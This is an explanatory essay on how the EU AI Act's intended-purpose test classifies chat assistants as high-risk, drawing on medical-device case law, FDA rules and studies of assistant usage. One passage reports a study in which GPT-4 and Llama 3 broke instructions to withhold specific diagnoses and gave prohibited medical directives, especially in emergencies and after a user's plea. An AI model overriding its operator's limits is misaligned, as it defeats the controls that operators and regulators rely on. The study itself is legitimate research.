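# Intended-Use Labels and the Reach of Risk-Based AI Regulation

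## How the EU AI Act decides which systems are high-risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on the sale, supply and use of AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It imposes the most extensive duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the use its developer intends for it. For example, software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but software sold for drafting emails is not. Chat assistants complicate this because one product can do both jobs, and the company that offers it also states what it is for. People disagree about whether that statement should determine the company's duties.

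### Risk-based regulation and the Act's classes

Risk-based regulation makes the strictness of the rules proportionate to the danger of the activity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, distinguish it from risk regulation more broadly, which aims to reduce risk but may treat every product alike. The AI Act combines the two. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

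The definition suggests a calculation, but the Commission has published no method for carrying one out, as Gasiola and colleagues point out. In practice the legislators made the main judgement in advance, by sorting kinds of AI and kinds of use into classes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts four:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material is the newest. It came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the AI omnibus, and took effect on 2 December 2026.
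- High risk. Providers may sell these systems, but only if they meet a long set of requirements.
- Limited risk. Duties of transparency apply, such as marking AI-generated content.
- Minimal risk. For everything else the Act merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

Gasiola and colleagues recognise only three risk levels, since some legal scholars deny that limited risk is a separate level. The number of levels matters less than how sharply a provider's duties increase at the high-risk threshold, from little more than transparency just below it to the full set just above it.

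### Providers, deployers, models and systems

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds a screening tool for its own personnel department is both. An employer who asks a chat assistant to sort the CVs it has received is a deployer, while a jobseeker who asks the same assistant to polish her CV is neither a deployer nor a provider. The Act applies to anyone who places a system on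 the Union market, wherever they are based.

The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component, such as a large language model developed by OpenAI, Google or Mistral. A system is the product people use, which adds an interface, instructions and often connections to other software. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Only a system can be high-risk. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

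A chat assistant comes under both sets of rules. It is a general-purpose AI system, which means a usable product that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. Its provider must therefore assess whether the assistant is high-risk, separately from any duties that apply to the underlying model. If one company or corporate group makes both the model and the system, the European Union has given the AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive authority to supervise the system, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. National authorities still supervise unrelated employers that use the assistant.

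### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act contains the classification rules and required the European Commission to issue guidelines on them by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) late, on 19 May, and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

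Under the product-safety route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the existing EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, a check that involves an outside body, before it goes on sale. The Commission gives AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The omnibus tightened this route by defining a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Features that serve only convenience or performance do not count. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into its own sectoral law, which the Commission must amend to match.

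The other route, through Article 6(2) and Annex III, is the one that matters most for chat assistants. Annex III covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. access to essential private and public services, including credit
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

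Annex III covers only specific uses within each of these areas. The list is exhaustive, although the European Commission can add to it through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. According to the Commission, "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system belongs on the list is whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Intended purpose means, roughly, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider makes this assessment before the system reaches the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Human review does not change the class, because it does not alter the area or the purpose for which the provider intends the system.

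A system that matches a listed use can still leave the class through an exemption, which the Commission calls the filter. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough. The provider must intend the system to

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of a human activity already completed,
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or
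- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning beforehand and register the system, but does not need permission.

In hiring, small differences in use can change how a system is classified. On the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores CVs against a job description and lists the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk, even though recruiters may override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. A tool that schedules interviews falls within the listed use but is exempt under the filter because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is outside Annex III, since the candidate controls it and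 the employer never sees its advice. A capable language model could power all three tools, and their technical abilities may overlap almost entirely. Their classification depends on the task, who controls the tool and how its output affects the hiring decision.

### What high-risk status requires, and from when

The provider of a high-risk system takes on duties that begin in development and last as long as the product is on sale. It must

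- run a risk management system, to identify risks and reduce them to an acceptable level
- use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria
- write technical documentation detailed enough for authorities to check compliance
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- meet requirements on robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity
- operate a quality management system within its own organisation
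- complete a conformity assessment before sale
- monitor the system afterwards and correct faults.

For Annex III systems, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment bodies only in biometrics, so the provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own conformity. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. A breach can lead to fines. For the assistants it supervises, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with an order.

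Certain deployers of Annex III systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. But the provider is still responsible for most of the work of making a high-risk system compliant. This work could be considerable for a general-purpose product, because the requirements depend on the purpose. A provider that accepted hiring, credit scoring and exam marking as purposes of a single assistant would have to deal with the risks of each.

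None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems on the product-safety route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

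Older products also have a grace period. If a provider lawfully placed a type of system on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how this will work for a chat assistant whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, no provider has yet had to choose its wording with them in force, so claims about whether providers will use wording to avoid them are still predictions.

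### The argument that a label lets a system escape

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for one post. A recruiter uploads the CVs and the job description to a general chat assistant, asks for the five best candidates, and invites those five to interview. The provider advertises the assistant for writing, research and analysis, and its terms of service exclude hiring decisions. If a vendor sold the same function as recruitment software, it would closely match the ranking tool that the Commission classes as high-risk. The applicants go through much the same process with the assistant, but its provider has declared a different purpose.

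A critic of the Act can build an argument on this case in five premises.

1. The duties attach to the declared purpose. Under Annex III the assistant is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use, and the provider is the party that defines that purpose.
2. The party that declares the purpose also bears the cost of the duties. It therefore has a reason to declare a purpose that carries none. Gasiola and colleagues describe a related danger, "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers manipulate the measurement of risk to obtain a lower class. The critic extends that worry to the wording of a label.
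3. A general-purpose system can perform listed uses whatever its provider declares. A sentence in the terms of service does not remove the assistant's ability to compare CVs.
4. People do use such systems for listed purposes. This is a claim about behaviour, and it needs evidence of what employers, banks, teachers and officials actually do with general assistants.
5. No other rule adequately covers that use. Possible candidates include the duties on general-purpose models, the employer's own duties, data protection law and the law against discrimination. Much hangs on "adequately", since a remedy for a rejected applicant is not the same protection as a check before the product goes on sale.

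The critic concludes that the label lets the system avoid the requirements for high-risk systems. Calling the product an assistant instead of recruitment software would remove the requirements for risk management, data checks and documentation, even if it ranked the same 200 people in the same order.

If a provider's duties depend on a product's declared purpose, but the product's abilities are not limited to that purpose, a gap can open even when the provider is honest and never thought about hiring. The cost of compliance gives the provider a motive to leave the gap open or widen it, which turns an oversight into something closer to evasion. Evidence of real use shows whether anyone is exposed. The strength of the conclusion also depends on whether other laws protect applicants. If they do so well enough, the assistant has avoided the high-risk class without leaving applicants unprotected.

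## Intended purpose as a legal test

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" and lists the documents that count as evidence of that intention. European lawmakers took the idea from product-safety law. Courts in Europe and regulators in the United States have long dealt with manufacturers who disclaim a use their product can serve. Their decisions are the best available guide to how much effect a disclaimer on a chat assistant might have.

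### The parts of the definition

Only the provider's intention counts. An employer who uploads CVs to a chat assistant intends to use it for hiring, but this does not change the purpose for which the provider put it on the market.

The provider's unexpressed hopes do not count either, because the definition covers only its instructions, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If a salesperson shows recruiters a slide in which the assistant ranks candidates, the slide is evidence, but an engineer's private hope that recruiters will discover the feature is not. The Commission interprets this list in its draft guidelines of May 2026. Providers can be expected to be most candid in the technical documentation, because they write it for authorities and not for customers. But the Act requires this documentation only for high-risk systems, so a provider that has classified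 its assistant as not high-risk may have none.

The definition also includes the specific context and conditions of use, which can matter as much as the technical task. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, imagines officials buying two face-recognition systems from one vendor for two airports. The systems use the same models and have passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs more. The officials conclude that both are the same product for border control, since passengers must queue anyway, while the vendor insists that they differ. On the officials' reading, "comparing documents" would be an incomplete statement of an AI system's purpose, and "comparing job applications for a recruiter drawing up a shortlist" would be much closer to complete.

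Intended purpose is easy to confuse with misuse the provider could have foreseen, with what the system can do, and with how people actually use it. The table applies all four concepts to the recruiter who ranks 200 applicants with a general assistant.

| Concept | In the hiring example | Effect on the provider's classification under Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Writing, research and analysis, according to the provider's materials | Decides it, subject to the exemptions |
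| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A recruiter ranks CVs although the terms exclude it | None, though providers of high-risk systems must manage such risks |
| Capability | The assistant can compare 200 CVs with a job description | None by itself |
| Actual use | The number of recruiters who really do this | None by itself |

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse does not have to be malicious, so the definition can cover a busy recruiter who has never read the terms of service. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of such misuse along with those of the intended use. Because that duty begins only after a system is classified as high-risk, a company that sells recruitment software must consider how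 recruiters might misuse it, but the high-risk rules do not require a company that sells a general assistant to consider whether recruiters will use it at all.

### Origins in product-safety law

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the concept of intended purpose to EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers must meet safety requirements before they sell a product. The requirements depend on what the product is for. For example, a manufacturer of geotextiles, which are permeable fabrics used to reinforce or drain the ground, must meet one European standard if it sells the fabric for roads and another if it sells it for dams.

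A seller who declares a purpose also takes on obligations to the buyer. Boine and Rolnick describe a French case in which a court cancelled the sale of a pony sold for competitions because it was two centimetres taller than advertised, which made it too tall to enter them. Claiming a purpose therefore exposes a seller to the risk of a cancelled sale, but a seller who says that a pony is unsuitable for competitions will not attract buyers who compete.

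The closest predecessor of the AI Act's definition of intended purpose is in medical-device law. Under Directive 93/42, the EU's medical-device law of 1993, a device's intended purpose was the use the manufacturer indicated in its labelling, instructions or promotional material. The directive also assigned devices to risk classes according to their intended purpose. The Medical Devices Regulation, which later replaced the directive, added sales materials, statements and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation to the list of sources. The AI Act's definition follows the same pattern, with technical documentation in place of the clinical evaluation.

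The intended-purpose test works well for a product with one function. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, calculates its scores from five or six variables and cannot do unrelated tasks such as marking exams. Its declared purpose, capability and actual use therefore largely coincide, and its developer knows which errors to look for and which groups of people to test it on. The AI Act relies on this when it requires tests with metrics and thresholds suited to the intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick conclude that the approach fits statistical software built for narrow tasks, the kind of AI that dominated public debate when the Commission was preparing its proposal.

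### Brain Products and the honest disclaimer

A dispute in medical-device law also involved a product that could do more than its manufacturer claimed. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a recorder of electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles that was used by cognitive science researchers. BioSemi's website described it as "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease", and it did not have the CE marking that medical devices need. Brain Products, a competitor that sold a similar recorder for clinical use with the marking, argued in the German courts that ActiveTwo needed the marking too, because a clinic could use it for diagnosis regardless of how BioSemi marketed it.

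Brain Products had the wording of the directive on its side. The definition of a medical device included articles for the "investigation" of a "physiological process", with no requirement that the investigation be medical. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether such a product was a device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose. In November 2012, in Case C-219/11, the Court answered that it was. As Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) reports, the judges relied on several features of the directive:

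- Its title referred to *medical* devices.
- Its text repeatedly mentioned patients, whereas ActiveTwo's subjects were healthy volunteers.
- A recital from 2007 excluded general-purpose software from the definition even when people used it in healthcare.
- It aimed to help goods move freely between member states.

Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, had recommended the same outcome. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* records his concern that a broader reading would make it impossible to market products designed for research. He also suggested an exception for products that by their nature can only be meant for medical purposes, which should count as medical devices even if their manufacturers do not describe them that way. The Court did not take this up. Covington points out that the Court also did not explain what should happen if a manufacturer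 sells a supposedly non-medical product to a hospital for medical use.

*Brain Products* helps the provider of a general assistant because it establishes that capability alone did not bring a product under the directive. The Advocate General's exception would not apply to a chat assistant either, because an assistant has many uses outside medicine. But the case helps only to a point, since BioSemi's customers really were researchers and nothing in the reported facts suggests that its disclaimer was false.

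Five years later the Court of Justice applied the same test to software. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually known as *Snitem*, a French trade association and Philips France challenged a decree that required separate national certification for prescribing software. The Court repeated that the manufacturer's purpose must be specifically medical and that use in a medical setting is not enough. It held that a program has a medical purpose if it checks a particular patient's data against a proposed prescription to detect dangerous interactions or excessive doses, but not if it only stores records or gives the generic name of a drug. If one product contains both kinds of module, only the medical modules need the CE marking. The Court thus inferred purpose partly from what the software did, which leaves a manufacturer less room to redescribe its product.

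In *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), decided on 2 July 2026, the Court gave function a more explicit role. The product was a blank plastic wristband for identifying hospital patients. Its manufacturer, Zebra, had promoted it with statistics on medical errors and the "five rights" of giving medication, such as the right patient and the right dose. A German trade association argued that this promotion made the wristband a medical device. The Court disagreed because the band only identified people, which a nameplate could also do.

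Lawyers differ on how the ruling applies to the opposite case, a product with a medical function but no declared medical purpose. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), a product must have both a stated medical purpose and an objective medical function. Taken literally, that would let a manufacturer avoid the regulation by stating no medical purpose, but the firm adds that removing medical language will not take a true device outside it. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) says more clearly that the functional test works in both directions, so it also stops manufacturers from evading the rules by deliberately leaving the purpose unstated. The Court did not have to decide this question because the wristband failed the functional test. *Brain Products* remains the closer precedent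 for a product that is capable of medical use but whose manufacturer disclaims it.

One detail of the judgment favours providers of adaptable products. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* notes that hospitals could later print patient data on the bands, but that this possibility did not affect the Court's classification at the point of supply. A general assistant also has no specific use when its provider supplies it, and the user gives it one with a prompt. The comparison is loose, however, because a printed wristband still only identifies a patient, while the right prompt can turn an assistant into something close to the prescribing software in *Snitem*.

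### Objective intent in American law

American law also defines a medical device by its intended use, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a wider range of evidence. Its regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, their statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which they distribute it can each show this intent. A company's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises can also count as evidence of intent.

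The FDA revised the regulation in 2021, after some companies and trade groups had argued that only promotional claims should count. It set out its reply in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021). If only claims counted, it argued, manufacturers could avoid regulation by leaving claims out or by making false ones. It supported this with decades of cases in which a disclaimer had failed:

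- Sellers of cocaine substitutes had labelled them as incense and "not for drug use". The court held that they were drugs because the overall circumstances revealed the sellers' intention.
- Sellers of synthetic marijuana had printed "not for human consumption" on the packet, with the same result.
- A website called bongmart.com sold nitrous oxide "For Food Use Only". Government lawyers prepared to prove that its owner knew customers inhaled the gas, and that they did.
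- Other people sold nitrous oxide in balloons outside a rock concert with no label at all. The court reasoned that the setting told buyers everything they needed to know, so the missing label might even strengthen the case against the sellers.

"Research use" labels have also failed when the sales contradicted them. The FDA cites sellers who offered cheaper versions of prescription products such as Viagra and Botox, some under the words "for research only". BioSemi also presented its recorder as a research product, and its disclaimer succeeded. The cases arose under different laws, but BioSemi was selling to researchers, while these sellers were offering substitutes for approved medicines. A research label is therefore persuasive only as far as it matches who actually buys the product and for what use.

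The rule does not treat a company as intending an unapproved new use of an authorised device solely because the company knows that healthcare providers use the device that way. This protects manufacturers from liability for doctors' independent choices, but it covers only devices that already have some lawful medical use, so a chatbot that has never gone through FDA review could not rely on it. The legal basis is also less settled than the long list of cases suggests. In a tobacco case in 2000, four dissenting Supreme Court justices rejected the view that only claims count, and the majority declined to decide the question. Companies also object to the regulation's mention of design. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) quotes the FDA's reply that the mention merely reflects the agency's longstanding policy.

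### Chatbots that give medical advice

General chatbots are a difficult case for both approaches, because their providers usually disclaim medical use while many people ask them about their health. In 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps professionals with diagnosis and treatment, from the definition of a device. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not be intended to analyse medical images. Another, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains, is that professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. This exemption does not cover software intended for patients, so providers of consumer chatbots usually rely on the argument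 that their products are outside the rules because they are not intended for medical use.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether a language model will stay within a non-device role when told to. Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, sets out the design and the figures below. The researchers told the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 that each was a support tool in a doctor's office, that it had no FDA authorisation, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or directives, especially in an emergency. They then presented scenarios from five medical specialties, each starting with a question about preventive care and then moving to an emergency, such as sepsis or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added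 a plea from an intern who did not know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, giving 25 responses per model at each stage.

On preventive care, both models' final answers complied with the instructions, although in four runs Llama 3 began to give forbidden advice before replacing it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama 3's contained specific diagnoses or treatments that the instructions prohibited. After the intern's plea, the figures were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama 3.

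The study was small, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. Breaking the instruction was not necessarily harmful, since telling a bystander to start resuscitation may save a life. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their table, which lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose. The result still matters for labels because the instructions were inside the product, where the model processed them before every answer, and they did not reliably confine it to a non-medical role. A disclaimer that appears only in the terms of service is even less likely to limit what a model does.

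Medical disclaimers in AI models' answers have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) measured how often successive generations of models included one when they answered clinical questions or interpreted medical images, including 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays. According to eMarketer, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. Advice to see a doctor did not by itself count as a disclaimer, so some of the other answers may still have urged caution. Even so, a company that disclaims medical use on its website while its product interprets a mammogram without any warning gives the FDA conflicting evidence about the product's intended use.

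In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI's announcement described it as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that this disclaimer should fail under the objective-intent rule. Martin and Peile expect people to ask about a persistent cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the cost of a doctor. They argue that if OpenAI has built no barriers against such questions, the omission is a deliberate design choice and therefore evidence of intent.

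But a company can leave a use unblocked without intending it, because blocking it would be difficult or would ruin other uses. If every unblocked use counted as intended, a product's intended purpose would include everything it can do. Martin and Peile have better evidence in OpenAI's addition of a service with "Health" in its name that takes in medical records and explains test results. That service is much closer to a medical purpose than an ordinary assistant that happens to answer a question about a cough. In Europe, *Snitem* supports the same conclusion, because software that interprets one patient's data is harder to present as a general tool. If the medical-device rules applied and required an outside body to assess the product, it would also be high-risk under the AI Act through the product-safety route, even if Annex III did not cover it.

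In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to mental health, arguing that language models providing therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices.

The FDA has so far done little with its wide view of evidence in this area. On 6 January 2026 it issued revised guidance on clinical decision support and on low-risk wellness products, and its commissioner presented both as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. But neither document specifically mentions AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They also consider it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without seeking public comment. Makers of general chatbots therefore have no specific answer about whether a disclaimer is enough, and Martin and Peile complain that the FDA leaves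 health chatbots unregulated.

### Certainty, control and the motive to disclaim

Despite these difficulties, there are good reasons to begin with the provider's stated purpose. A company needs to know which rules apply before it sells a product, and it can learn this from its own documents, whereas it cannot know how strangers will use the product. Hospital Pharmacy Europe considered *Brain Products* important because it clarified the position of products that have a diagnostic function but no medical purpose. A test based on capability alone would have required medical certification for BioSemi's research recorder because a clinic might have bought one.

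The provider designs the product, chooses the training data and can run the tests, so it makes sense to give it duties that match the uses it has planned for and to hold it to what it has promised. Ferrario describes the intended purpose as part of the baseline for everything that follows, from the first conformity assessment to the decision whether an update has created a legally new system. A vague statement of purpose weakens that baseline, so he recommends that providers, including those of generative systems, describe intended purpose more precisely and in terms that others can test.

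The objection is that the provider both writes the statement of intended purpose and bears the obligations that follow from it, so it has an incentive to leave out high-risk uses. The market limits this incentive for narrow products. A company cannot easily sell recruitment software without telling recruiters what it does, and once it tells them, it has declared a high-risk purpose. But recruiters already know that a general assistant can compare documents, so its provider can disclaim hiring and still keep the customers who use it for hiring.

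The American approach reduces this problem but is less predictable, since the FDA and the courts weigh all the circumstances case by case. It may also be applied only after people have been harmed. In one case that the FDA cites, a man sold a cough-suppressant ingredient for recreational use, and five of his customers died in the four months his company operated. The court accepted the FDA's jurisdiction and he received a 77-month sentence, but nobody had reviewed the product before it was sold. The AI Act relies on checks before sale, so it needs a test that a provider can apply at that stage.

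The objective intent test also works best against sellers who only pretend to disclaim a use. The sellers of fake incense would have had almost no business without the use they disclaimed. The provider of a general assistant, however, may earn most of its revenue from programming, writing and research, and may sincerely prefer that no one use its product to choose employees or diagnose an illness. A regulator who examined the provider's conduct might find that it matched the label.

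## Why general-purpose AI has no single intended purpose

The intended-purpose test depends on a company deciding what a product is for before selling it. The provider of a chat assistant leaves most of that decision to its customers, who make it again with every prompt.

### Open-ended use

A product's use is open-ended when nobody can list its tasks in advance, because each user sets the task when they use it. Many products have several uses without being open-ended, and product law works fairly well for them.

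Some products, such as the prescribing software in *Snitem*, have several functions that the maker can list. The software's developers built each function deliberately, so they could name and test it, and the Court of Justice could treat the medical modules separately from the rest.

Other products are adaptable, meaning their owners can turn them into something the maker did not plan. A personnel department can turn a spreadsheet into a scoring sheet for applicants, and a bank can fine-tune a language model, or retrain it, on the bank's own loan records. The maker may not know about these changes. But adaptation takes work. Someone at the bank chooses the data, decides what the model should predict and checks whether it does, so at some point an identifiable company settles on a purpose and could run the tests that purpose requires.

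A chat assistant can be put to a new use without being retrained, renamed or resold. A recruiter can ask it to rank 200 CVs and, five minutes later, to write a birthday message for a colleague. The hiring purpose exists only in her prompt, which the provider did not write and may never read, and it lasts about as long as the conversation.

This flexibility comes from how developers train the underlying models. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "foundation models" for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They warned that researchers did not clearly understand what such models could do. A provider cannot have intended a use it had not yet discovered. Boine and Rolnick give chess as an example. OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-4 the game, but the model could play it,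 badly, probably because its training data included descriptions of games. Boine and Rolnick therefore define a general-purpose system by what it can do, whether or not its provider meant it to.

### Regulating a tool with many functions

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares general-purpose AI models to a Swiss army knife. AI with a single function is like an ordinary tool, which a regulator can assess by how well it does its one job. AI was already hard to regulate because its designs, uses and problems vary so much, and a multifunctional model makes this harder by putting much of that variety into one product. If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty, because a model's developer, unlike a knife's maker, may not know everything the product can do.

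Coglianese and Crum then ask which kind of rule could work. A prescriptive rule requires every company to take the same measure, but a measure that makes essay marking fairer does nothing about malicious code. A performance standard sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it, while liability makes them pay for harm afterwards. Both are more flexible, but Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators could monitor and enforce them across so many uses. They favour management-based regulation, which requires companies to identify their products' risks, plan how to control them and keep reviewing the plan. They would apply it to organisations that use AI as well as to developers.

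Much of what the AI Act requires of high-risk providers is already management-based, above all the risk management system. On this account, the Act has difficulty with chat assistants mainly because its duties depend on the declared purpose, rather than because of what those duties require. Management-based rules also have a weakness, because a company with a reason to declare few purposes also has a reason to find few risks, and only a capable regulator will notice the omissions. Coglianese and Crum accept that the approach depends on well-funded agencies with skilled staff.

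### Why the Act's duties do not fit

Boine and Rolnick argue that the duties are also wrong for general-purpose systems, because they assume that a developer chooses a purpose before building the system. For example, the training data must have statistical properties suited to the people whom the system will assess. A company that builds recruitment software for German hospitals can check whether its data represents nurses who apply for jobs in Germany, but the developer of a general model would have to do the same for welders, Spanish students and Polish borrowers. Accuracy requirements raise the same problem, because a level that is good enough for recognising songs may be far too low for immigration decisions.

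Boine and Rolnick conclude that even a willing provider could not comply, for two reasons. Different uses would need different methods and datasets from the start, which defeats the purpose of a general system, and there are too many possible uses to prepare for. The second reason is weaker, because a provider would have to prepare only for the listed uses, and Boine and Rolnick's table of the 2021 proposal contains just 21. A large AI company could certainly test its assistant on ranking CVs or marking essays. The first reason still applies, because the company could not easily test the assistant on every employer's vacancies and applicants.

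If the provider cannot comply, the law could place the duties on whoever puts the system to a high-risk use. Boine and Rolnick foresee three outcomes:

- Users ignore the rules, as many did with European data protection law.
- Nobody uses general systems for high-risk work, because compliance is too burdensome or the providers restrict access.
- Users do what the Act requires, which means examining the training data, writing the technical documentation and usually fine-tuning the model.

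They consider the last outcome unlikely because these users are often schools, courts and emergency services with little money or technical expertise. A large bank might manage it if the provider gave it access to the data.

Some harms would fall outside the high-risk class even if providers were completely honest in their labels. Boine and Rolnick mention lawyers who filed briefs containing precedents that a chatbot had invented. Annex III covers systems that assist judicial authorities, which do not include a client's lawyer. They also cite researchers who turned a drug-discovery model into a generator of some 40,000 toxic compounds, a danger that better training data would not have removed. These cases are a reason to regulate general models, but they do not support the critic's argument about labels, which concerns uses that the Act already lists.

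### What people do with general assistants

The critic's third premise was that a general-purpose system can perform listed uses whatever its provider declares. Boine and Rolnick cite an experiment in which researchers used a large language model to reproduce the reoffending scores of COMPAS. Bias in such scores was one of the few concrete harms that the European Commission had described in its 2020 White Paper on AI, so a general model could already do a job that the Commission had in mind when it designed the rules. Instructions do not reliably remove such abilities. In the medical chatbot study, both models gave advice that the researchers had told them to withhold. The premise holds even if general models do these jobs poorly, and an inaccurate ranking is a greater risk to an applicant than an accurate one.

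The fourth premise, that people use general assistants in these ways, is harder to test. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's consumer accounts, using automated classifiers to protect users' privacy. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and writing was the most common use at work.

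The study has no category for hiring, lending or benefits. A request to compare CVs might fall under writing, information or data analysis, depending on how the recruiter phrased it. The sample also left out business accounts, which many employers probably use. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so even a use that made up one message in ten thousand would have come to 1.8 million messages a week.

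Anthropic's study *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched more than four million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, to the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the total, and in about 36% of occupations people used Claude for at least a quarter of the associated tasks. The method doesn't identify who is doing the task, so a jobseeker practising interview questions can look much like a personnel officer preparing them.

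Anthropic's *How educators use Claude* (2025) examined about 74,000 conversations from accounts with higher-education email addresses. Preparing courses accounted for 57% of them and assessing students' performance for 7%, or roughly 5,000 conversations. In almost half of the grading conversations, educators handed most of the task to Claude. Annex III lists student assessment as a high-risk use, so this is good evidence that people use a general assistant for at least one high-risk purpose. The study does not show how many of the results became official marks, or whether teachers changed them first.

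Surveys cover more occupations, but rely on what people say about themselves:

- **Employment.** Resume Builder, a company that sells help with CVs, surveyed 1,342 American managers in 2025. About 60% said they relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them, and ChatGPT was the most common main tool. Among those managers, 77% used AI when deciding on promotions and 64% when deciding on dismissals.
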